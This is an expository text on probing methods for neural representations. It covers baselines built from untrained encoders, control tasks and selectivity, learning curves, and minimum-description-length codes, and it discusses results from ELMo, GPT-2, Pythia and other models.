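Wieting and Kiela built three untrained sentence encoders on top of trained GloVe embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word. One applies a random projection to each embedding and pools the results, another is a random LSTM, and the third is an echo state network. Each produces 4,096 numbers per sentence, which go to a linear classifier. On ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word embeddings.

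Probing untrained encoders shows what recurrence adds to projection alone. At detecting swapped neighbouring words, the plain projection scored 49.8%, the random LSTM 55.2% and the echo state network 62.9%, while the trained encoders InferSent and SkipThought scored 57.3% and 69.4%. Identifying a word in the sentence doesn't require word order, and the plain projection scored 97.1% on that task, higher than both trained encoders.

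The projection also beat the unprojected average, which scored 87.5% on the word task. Averaging the projected embeddings gives a linear probe no new functions, because multiplying by the random matrix and then by the probe's matrix equals multiplying by a single matrix. Max pooling isn't linear, so it can give the probe new functions. But a vector of 4,096 numbers also gives a linear probe more than 13 times as many weights as a vector of 300. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random projection of the same size.

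In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) measured how much of ELMo's gain over word embeddings alone could come from random layers. They kept ELMo's trained word layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices (matrices that preserve lengths and angles, apart from any dimensions they drop). An MLP probe then used the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence to predict labels such as the grammatical relation between them. Averaged over their tasks, the probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, was 75.4 with the trained word layer alone and 84.4 with the full ELMo. The learned upper weights accounted for over 70% of the difference, so the random layers contributed less than three points.

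The random layers also contributed mostly local information. On grammatical relations between two words, the random ELMo's score fell rapidly as the words got further apart, whereas the trained ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight positions further apart. Tenney and colleagues also gave a probe the word layer's vectors for one neighbour on each side. This closed 72% of the gap to the full ELMo, much more than the random LSTM states did.

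### When the embeddings are random too

Wieting and Kiela repeated their ten practical tasks with random word embeddings, and the best scores fell by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 9.3 points on one sentiment task but only 0.9 on recognising paraphrases. They attribute the difference to words that were missing from the classifier's training data. A random vector is enough to show that such a word occurs in both of the sentences being compared, but it doesn't indicate whether the word is positive or negative, which matters for sentiment.

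The scale of the random weights also matters. With trained embeddings, Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM averaged about 82 under common ways of setting the initial weights, but 69.4 when they drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A poor score from one untrained network may therefore be due to an unsuitable scale rather than a limit of the architecture.

Word embeddings are not a factor in speech networks, which take the sound signal as input. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained and fully random versions of a transformer and two recurrent networks. One linear probe predicted the phoneme (speech sound) at each moment from the activations at that moment. On the recurrent networks, it did nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones, and it did better on the random networks' upper layers than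 on their lower ones. Chrupała and colleagues point out that each recurrent layer combines a moment's features with those of the moment before, which helps because a phoneme lasts longer than one time step.

In the random transformer, accuracy stayed flat across layers and well below the trained transformer's. The researchers suggest that self-attention mixes all moments of the recording at once, so random attention adds no particular information about nearby sounds. Residual connections would also produce a flat curve if they carried the input upwards while the random blocks added nothing useful.

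A different probe, which predicted the phonemes in an utterance from activations pooled over its whole length, reversed the conclusion about recurrent networks. From the first recurrent layer onwards, it did much better on trained networks than on random ones, because a random network's activations tend to cancel out when averaged over time. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the single-moment probe, they would have concluded that learning has little effect on how recurrent networks encode speech sounds.

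### Random encoders in 2026

Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to scientific data in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. They probed encoders for time projection chambers, detectors that record a charged particle's track as a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and a charge. They compared ResNet, a convolutional network with 21 million weights, with a PointNet-style network with only 83,840. Both produce 512 numbers per event. In the untrained versions, all the weights are random, and neither network has embeddings to train.

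The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe, averaged over five runs. The trained encoders had learned a simpler two-way classification on data from the same detector.

| Task | Most frequent class | Random ResNet | Trained ResNet | Random PointNet | Trained PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle type and energy, magnesium-20 | 54.3 | 91.1 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| Number of tracks, oxygen-16 | 48.2 | 60.1 | 70.1 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
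| Three or four tracks, boron-10 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 89.9 |

The random PointNet beat the trained ResNet on every task, with less than half a percent as many weights. The likely explanation is PointNet's design, which applies the same function to each point separately and then takes the maximum over all points. Even with random weights, many of its outputs measure how far the track extends in some direction or how high the charge gets. Wheeler and colleagues assigned the magnesium labels from the particles' range and energy, which are closely related to those measurements.

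Pretraining can also make little measurable difference on medical tasks. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested BIOT, a model pretrained on recordings of electrical activity such as brain waves. The pretrained model scored 0.836 at distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and a copy with fully random weights scored 0.835. The pretrained model scored higher at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, 0.687 to 0.633, but the uncertainty interval for that difference included zero. The study used only one random copy of BIOT.

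The largest language model in these comparisons is OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its weights from every stage of training, including step 0. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used it to examine a test in which researchers disturb a model's activations and ask the model where the disturbance is. They gave the model nine numbered sentences and added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation vector, at every word of one sentence. They then trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. At step 0, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at the chance level of 11.1%.

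Rubin and colleagues also created three fully random networks and removed the question from the prompt. With a vector eight times the typical length, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. With a vector of typical length, its accuracy was close to chance. Residual connections alone cannot explain this result, because they carry information up through the layers only within a single position. When the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the disturbed sentence, the trace disappeared.

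They conclude that a model that can locate such a disturbance does not necessarily have general access to its own computation, since the location can be partly recovered even from a random network. The probe also learned something narrow. On new sentences, it scored between 20.6% and 28.9% when they were numbered, but about 11% to 12% when they were not.

### What training changes

A network needs little or no training to encode word identity, sentence length and the order of neighbouring words, because simple operations preserve them. Distinct words keep distinct vectors under projection, a maximum taken over more words tends to be higher, and recurrence mixes each word with those just before it. Phrase structure and relations between distant words depend much more on training. In Conneau and colleagues' table, the trained LSTM beats averaged embeddings by 13.8 points on top-level phrase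 structure and by 9.3 on whether the object is singular or plural. The random LSTM beats them by 3.7 and 2.1 points, which is 27% and 23% of the trained LSTM's gains and in line with Tenney and colleagues' figure of less than 30%.

Training can also make a property harder to extract. Translation training lowered accuracy on the word task from 88.8% to 58.3%. A trained network may therefore have reorganised the information a great deal even if it scores no higher than its untrained counterpart.

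The random score also depends on the architecture, which people choose to suit their data. PointNet and ResNet received the same points, yet on the boron task a probe could count tracks from the random PointNet but not from the random ResNet. The random PointNet's representation does contain the information the probe finds, but it would be wrong to credit training for it.

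## How can we tell whether the probe memorised the task?

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test that complements the comparison between trained and untrained encoders. It keeps the encoder and the kind of probe the same but changes the labels. They give every word type a random label and train a probe to predict it. The encoder was trained before these labels existed, so it can't have learned them. If the probe predicts them correctly in new text, it must have memorised them from its own training data.

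In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word's label depends only on its type, so a probe that has memorised the label can reuse it in any sentence. They draw each type's label independently of the others, so the similarity between *dog* and *cat* doesn't help the probe, which has to memorise each label separately.

### Building the control tasks

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assign each word type one of the 45 tags at random, with probability proportional to how often the tag occurs in the corpus. Each tag is then about as frequent in the control task as in the real one.

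Their other task is dependency edge prediction. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root depends on another word in the sentence, its parent. The probe has to choose each word's parent from the words in the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: the word's parent is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. Giving each type a random position would not work, because position 12, for example, does not exist in a five-word sentence.

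This example uses a toy vocabulary of five words: *the*, *dog*, *ran*, *back* and *hurt*. The table shows one possible draw, applied to the sentence "the dog ran back".

| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real parent | Control rule | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | DT | NN | dog | last word | back |
| dog | NN | VBD | ran | itself | dog |
| ran | VBD | NN | none (root) | first word | not scored |
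| back | RB | DT | ran | first word | the |

In "the back hurt", *back* is a noun instead of an adverb, and its parent is *hurt*. Its control tag is still DT, and its control parent is still the first word. A probe that has memorised both from "the dog ran back" will also predict them correctly here, without any information about the grammar of either sentence.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, for the same kind of probe on the same representation. If one probe reaches 97% on real tags and another of the same design reaches 70% on random ones, the selectivity is 27 points.

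### The highest possible control accuracy

Even a perfect memory can't give 100% on a control task, because some words in the test text never occur in the probe training data. Let *s* be the share of test tokens whose type does occur there. A probe that has memorised every label is right on all of these. For the remaining tokens, nothing in training points to the label, so the best strategy is to guess the most frequent one, which is right with some probability *c*. The ceiling is therefore

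*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

If 97% of test tokens have a type that appeared in the training data, and the most frequent label covers 13% of the rest, the ceiling on control-task accuracy is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.13, or 97.4%. A probe that memorised the label of every training type would reach this ceiling, so if it scored 97.3% on real tags, its selectivity would be about zero. The ceiling doesn't apply to real tags, because a probe can tag a new word from its context or its similarity to words in the training data.

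At the other extreme, *s* is zero. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed the Pythia language models for statistics such as the probability of a word given the word before it. They kept the word sequences in the test data out of the training data, so memorising the training data could not help the control probe on the test data. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, was negative, so subtracting it made the selectivity higher than the score on the real task. Selectivity does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise here.

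### What probes on ELMo could memorise

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, using the first LSTM layer of ELMo. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each candidate parent of a word as *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, where *h*ⱼ and *h*ᵢ are the vectors for the parent and the word, and *A* is a matrix of learned weights. The MLPs for this task take the two vectors joined together.

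| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

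Replacing the linear probe with a one-layer MLP adds 0.1 points of tagging accuracy on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's greater capacity. The MLP's gain of 3.3 points on dependency edges is too large to attribute to capacity so easily, and they conclude that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract.

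The text of their paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 without regularisation, but the table lists 16.7 for the same probe with dropout. The correct figure without regularisation is 6.6, so the bilinear probe's advantage over the MLPs is smaller than the text implies.

By Cover's count, a linear probe on about 1,000 activations can fit arbitrary yes/no labels on only about 2,000 points, far fewer than the 44,210 word types in the corpus. The linear probe can still score 71.2% on random tags because a few very common words, such as *the* and *of*, make up much of any text. A probe can therefore score well by memorising those and getting most rare words wrong.

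The negative selectivity means that the one-layer MLP learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learned real dependencies. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models for the distance between a word and its parent and for a word's depth in the dependency tree. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training but was negative in both models at all 19 stages they examined. They explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the activations, whereas distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. A representation can therefore contain a good deal of syntax and still produce negative selectivity.

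### Which limits on capacity help?

Hewitt and Liang tried to make their probes more selective by limiting them in five ways. They reduced the hidden layer size (or, for linear and bilinear probes, the rank of the weight matrix), applied weight decay, used fewer training sentences, stopped training early, and used dropout. Dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time.

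The table compares the default probes with probes trained with moderate dropout and probes whose settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high selectivity. Each cell gives accuracy on the real task, with selectivity in brackets.

| Task and probe | Default | With dropout | Picked for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| Tagging, one-layer MLP | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
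| Tagging, two-layer MLP | 97.3 (4.2) | 97.4 (3.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| Edges, one-layer MLP | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |
| Edges, two-layer MLP | 93.9 (1.9) | 94.7 (1.3) | 92.8 (3.0) |

Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units made the tagging MLPs much more selective and barely reduced their accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual MLP probes, with hundreds of hidden units, are far larger than they need to be. Weight decay also increased selectivity, especially on dependency edges, but only at the right strength, and Hewitt and Liang found no obvious way to choose it in advance. Early stopping made little difference on tagging, but it made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

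Dropout can make a probe more selective, but not reliably. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both tagging MLPs but made the bilinear probe much more selective, and on that probe it did better than the settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand. Dropout narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that has memorised the labels of common words has no such gap on those words, because they recur in the test text.

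The number of weights is also a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, the hand-picked one-layer MLP had a control accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 71.2% for the full linear probe, although it had at most about as many weights. With 1,000 input activations, the linear probe would have 45,000 weights. The MLP would have about 10,000 with 10 hidden units, the figure in the table's caption, or 47,000 with 45 hidden units, the figure in the text.

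Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences made tagging probes more selective, which suggests that learning real tags takes fewer examples than memorising random ones. On dependency edges, using less training data also greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Some of the gain in selectivity would occur even if the probe memorised perfectly, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers *s* and therefore the ceiling on control accuracy.

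### How equal accuracies can hide a difference

Several studies had found that probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained character-based word embeddings. Control accuracy is accuracy minus selectivity.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
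|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The difference between ELMo's second layer and the untrained LSTM is much larger on random tags than on the real task. On the real task, the linear probe scores 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained LSTM, and the MLP scores 0.1 points lower. On random tags, the linear probe scores over ten points lower on ELMo's second layer, and the MLP scores over seven points lower.

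Two probes can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. Suppose the first probe can easily identify the word behind each vector. It can learn every word's usual tag from the treebank, which gives about 92% accuracy, and gain the last few points from crude clues about neighbouring words. The second probe uses vectors that make words harder to identify but already place nouns in one region and verbs in another. Both probes might score 96.5%, but the second owes more of its score to what the encoder learned. Hewitt and Liang argue that ELMo's second layer is closer to the second case. A probe there has less access to word identity, so it must get more of its accuracy from properties that emerged in training.

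This inference is plausible, but the control task doesn't prove it. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, not how much it relies on memory when it learns real tags. Real tags are also easier to learn from word identity than random ones, because similar words tend to share a tag. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) is suitably cautious in comparing ELMo's layers. The selectivity figures fit the idea that the first layer scores higher because it makes word identity easier to access, but the post says only that they reopen the question.

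On dependency edges, accuracy alone is enough to show the benefit of training. The bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM, 89.7% on the trained LSTM's first layer and 84.5% on its second, with selectivities of −4.3, 6.7 and 6.2. The first layer scored highest on both measures. Selectivity is most useful when the real task can nearly be solved from word identity, as with tagging.

### The lookup-table objection

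Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language because they give each word type only one label, so *love* would always be a noun or always a verb. They also point out that the best possible solver is a lookup table with no learned weights. It returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most frequent label for any new word. They give its accuracy as 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), where *s* is the share of tokens whose word appeared in training and *c* is the accuracy of the guess for new words. This is the same ceiling in another form.

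One can reply that a control task is supposed to be easy for a memoriser, since it is meant to measure memorising. A probe also receives a vector rather than a word, so it has to learn to recognise the word from the vector before it can look anything up.

But if recognising the word is part of the task, control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) demonstrated this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They tested a linear probe, an MLP and a method without a separate classifier, in which they trained a string of artificial tokens to put before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights, including the embeddings, were all random.

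| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Random: real tags | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy was lower on the random network than on the trained one for all three methods, so it does not measure only a method's capacity to memorise. The two tests also give conflicting results for prompting. Its selectivity of 19.8 on the trained network suggests that it memorises the most, but on the random network it barely beat the 12.6% scored by always choosing the most frequent tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

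In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, probes learned random tags more easily from the untrained encoder than from the trained ones. That encoder kept its trained word embeddings, and its random LSTM barely obscured them. Random embeddings also give every word a distinct vector, but in Li and colleagues' experiment they were evidently harder for a probe to learn from.

Selectivity therefore describes a combination of probe, encoder and data, and no fixed value makes a probe acceptable. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and reported 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones. They considered this 33-point difference to be in line with accepted probes. It is far higher than the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's one-layer MLP, but that doesn't show that the RoBERTa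 probe was less able to memorise. The corpora, encoders and tag sets were all different, and Starace and colleagues stopped training the control probe after the same number of steps as the real one.

### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising. Knowing a language involves memorising a lot, most obviously words, but choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly.

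It matters, though, whether the probe or the encoder does the memorising. Suppose an encoder gives each word an unrelated vector, and the probe learns from the treebank that *dog* is a noun. The probe has then memorised the tag, and it could have learned a different set of labels just as well. If the encoder has already grouped *dog* with other nouns, the probe needs only a few examples to learn the group's label. This grouping doesn't count against the encoder in a control task, because the random labels don't follow the groups.

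The objection is stronger against treating selectivity as a score to maximise. A probe can become more selective by being too weak to memorise, but it may then also be too weak to find what the encoder has learned. Hewitt and Liang themselves recommend considering an MLP when a property may be encoded non-linearly, as some of the information about dependency edges seems to be. In their hand-picked settings, the one-layer MLP on dependency edges gained 6.9 points of selectivity but lost 1.8 points of accuracy.

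The two papers also differ on how to interpret the same tagging errors. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP mistook singular proper nouns ending in *-s* for plural ones more often than their linear probe did, as in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." They suggest that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that the encoder had not made, but they present this as a hypothesis and did not test it on the encoder itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so it was less likely to give a misleading picture of the encoder. However, the overall difference in tagging accuracy was only 0.1 points, which is too small to be strong evidence for either interpretation.

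Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline, but they replace control tasks with control functions, which keep the real labels and reduce the representation to the word's identity.

### Beyond single words

Control tasks suit word-level labels because words recur. On average, each word type in the Wall Street Journal corpus occurs about 21 times. Whole sentences hardly ever recur, so if each sentence has its own random label, *s* is close to zero and the ceiling on control-task accuracy falls to chance, however powerful the probe. Selectivity is then the real-task accuracy minus chance.

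*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual multiple-choice test a random answer from A to D, and treats above-chance accuracy on these answers as a sign of the probe's capacity. It trains the probe on four fifths of the questions and tests it on the rest, in rotation. Unless the same question appears in both parts, this test can't detect memorisation, because a probe that had memorised every training answer would still score about 25% on the test questions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has a similar control, which shuffles complete sets of labels between sequences. On a parity task, where guessing gives 50%, probes trained on the shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100%. This gap shows that the real labels follow some pattern in the activations, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

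Random labels can still expose a misleading scoring method. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes had to predict an object's colour, and a prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's top ten answers. On the base Llama model, the probe trained on real labels succeeded 82.4% of the time, while the control probe, trained on random labels, succeeded 88.2% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by ranking colours highly whatever the object was. The control probe matched or beat the real one in all six models, and all six high scores were treated as null results.

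A better adaptation starts by identifying the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and inserts them into a run where the model must answer at once. A probe predicts from the activations whether this will lead to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting their position in the reasoning. The study therefore assigns random labels by position instead of by word, so a probe can learn them only by detecting position. A further control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

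The study scores its probes by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for random labels tied to position and 0.552 for labels shuffled within positions. Position therefore helps somewhat, but it accounts for only a small part of the probe's success on the real labels.

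In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) combined random labels with a range of probe sizes. They studied π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their probes predict how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They trained a linear probe and MLPs with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, first on the real values and then on the same values shuffled across all the activations. The gap in performance between the real and shuffled values stayed large even for the largest probes. They take this as evidence that task progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

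As with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' random image labels, memorising the shuffled values doesn't help on new data. No probe could do better on new shuffled values than always predicting the middle value, which is wrong by 0.25 on average if the values are evenly spread. On new recordings, the gap between the real and shuffled results therefore confirms that the real values are predictable from the activations, and the range of probe sizes shows that this doesn't depend on one choice of probe. Neither result separates what the model learned from what the probe learned. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a linear probe directly on the raw observations. It failed completely on recordings from outside the training distribution, with predictions far beyond the 0 to 1 scale, whereas the probe on the model's activations reached an R² of 0.81.

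Shuffling the labels also didn't show what the probe was responding to. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same. The robot should have been making no progress on the new task, yet the linear probe's predictions hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to predict progress from the images alone.

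## How does the amount of probe training data change the answer?

A learning curve plots a probe's performance on new text against the number of labelled examples it was trained on. A reported score is one point on this curve. If the curves for two representations cross, the amount of training data determines which representation looks better.

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found such a crossing in ELMo. They trained MLP probes to tag parts of speech from ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, and from the two LSTM layers above it. The table gives each probe's loss on new text, where lower is better.

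| Training labels | Word layer | First LSTM layer | Second LSTM layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With 461 labels, the word layer beats the second LSTM layer and nearly ties with the first, but with 474,838 labels it is far behind both. A likely reason is that the word layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe quickly learns the usual tags of common words but can't tell which tag a word like *back* has in a given sentence.

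Zhang and Bowman found a clearer difference between trained and untrained encoders when they cut the probe's training data to 10% and 1%, but there is no rule for choosing the percentage. An alternative is to use the whole learning curve, which plots the probe's performance against the amount of training data.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits to send that label. A label with probability 1/4 takes two bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.97 takes about 0.04 bits.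 The sum over all labels is the probe's usual training loss, measured in bits.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the description length includes the bits needed for both the probe and the labels. Otherwise Alice could use a huge probe that had memorised every label, and the labels would need almost no bits.

With the online code, Bob gets the probe without Alice sending any weights. They agree in advance on its architecture, random seed and training procedure.

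1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels.
2. Both train the probe on these labels. They follow the same procedure, so they get the same weights.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, up to number *t*₂, and Bob uses his copy to decode them.
4. Both train a new probe on all *t*₂ labels, and they continue in this way until Bob has every label.

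If *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels, the online codelength is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ),

where *j* runs over the labels in the block after *t*ᵢ. Alice always encodes labels that the current probe has not seen, so memorising earlier labels saves bits only if they help predict later ones. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block is 0.1% of the data, and the total then roughly doubles with each block until it reaches 100%.

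Suppose Alice tags 800 words, each with one of four tags. A uniform code uses two bits per word, or 1,600 bits in total. The table compares two invented representations, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
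| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| All | | | 500 | | 720 |

After training on 400 labels, the two probes perform equally well, but B's codelength is longer because its probe learned more slowly.

Each total in the table is a block's width multiplied by the loss at that point on the learning curve, so the codelength is the area under a staircase version of the loss curve. If each block contains one label, the codelength is the sum of the losses at every training size.

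Voita and Titov also use the online code to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the probe itself. They take the length of the online code and subtract the bits that the final probe, trained on all the data, would need to encode the same labels. If that is 160 bits for both A and B, the estimates for their probes are 340 and 560 bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They showed that the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained network, under a code suited to the networks this training procedure produces. The probe may therefore be simpler than the difference suggests.

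### Sending the weights

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Voita and Titov's main probe has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. A uniform code for all the tags in the training data takes only about five million bits.

Alice and Bob save most of this cost by treating the weights as uncertain. They agree on a prior distribution *α* over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution *β*. The codelength is

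KL(*β* ‖ *α*) + the expected number of bits for the labels, with weights drawn from *β*.

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far *β* has moved from the prior. If a weight can vary widely without affecting the predictions, Alice can specify it imprecisely, which takes few bits. Training minimises the whole sum. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours zero weights, so training also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they take to encode.

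### Codelength on random tags

Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online: real | Online: control | Variational: real | Variational: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
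| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On the word layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags have a 75% longer online code. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong answer here and codelength the right one. That judgment of accuracy is a little harsh, because the probe does end up better at predicting the random tags. A word's vector in this layer is the same in every sentence, so it determines the word's random tag but not always its real one. The longer code means that reaching the higher accuracy takes more examples or a more complex probe.

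The variational code shows directly that fitting random tags takes a more complex probe. On the first LSTM layer, training kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

Some of the extra codelength on the control task comes from the random tags rather than the encoder. Even with a perfect memory, Bob has to learn each word type's tag once, which could take up to 243,000 bits for 44,210 types at up to 5.5 bits each. Comparing layers is more informative because the random tags are the same for each layer. Their online codelength grows from 302,000 bits on the word layer to 717,000 on the second LSTM layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that word identity is harder to recover there.

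Codelength also ranked the layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, accuracy was higher on the first LSTM layer than on the second (97.48% versus 97.31%), but with another it was lower (97.38% versus 97.48%). The layers' codelengths stayed clearly apart across five seeds. Across ten probe designs, the online code for real tags took 87,000 to 96,000 bits on the first layer and 107,000 to 116,000 on the second. On the control task, codelength still varied greatly with probe size, from 696,000 to 1,016,000 bits on the second layer.

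### Codelength on random layers

Voita and Titov next compared the trained ELMo with a version from Tenney and colleagues that keeps the trained word layer but has random weights above it. The table shows accuracy and online codelength (in thousands of bits) for the word layer and the first LSTM layer.

| Task | Accuracy: word layer | Accuracy: random LSTM | Accuracy: trained LSTM | Code: word layer | Code: random LSTM | Code: trained LSTM |
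|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
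| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

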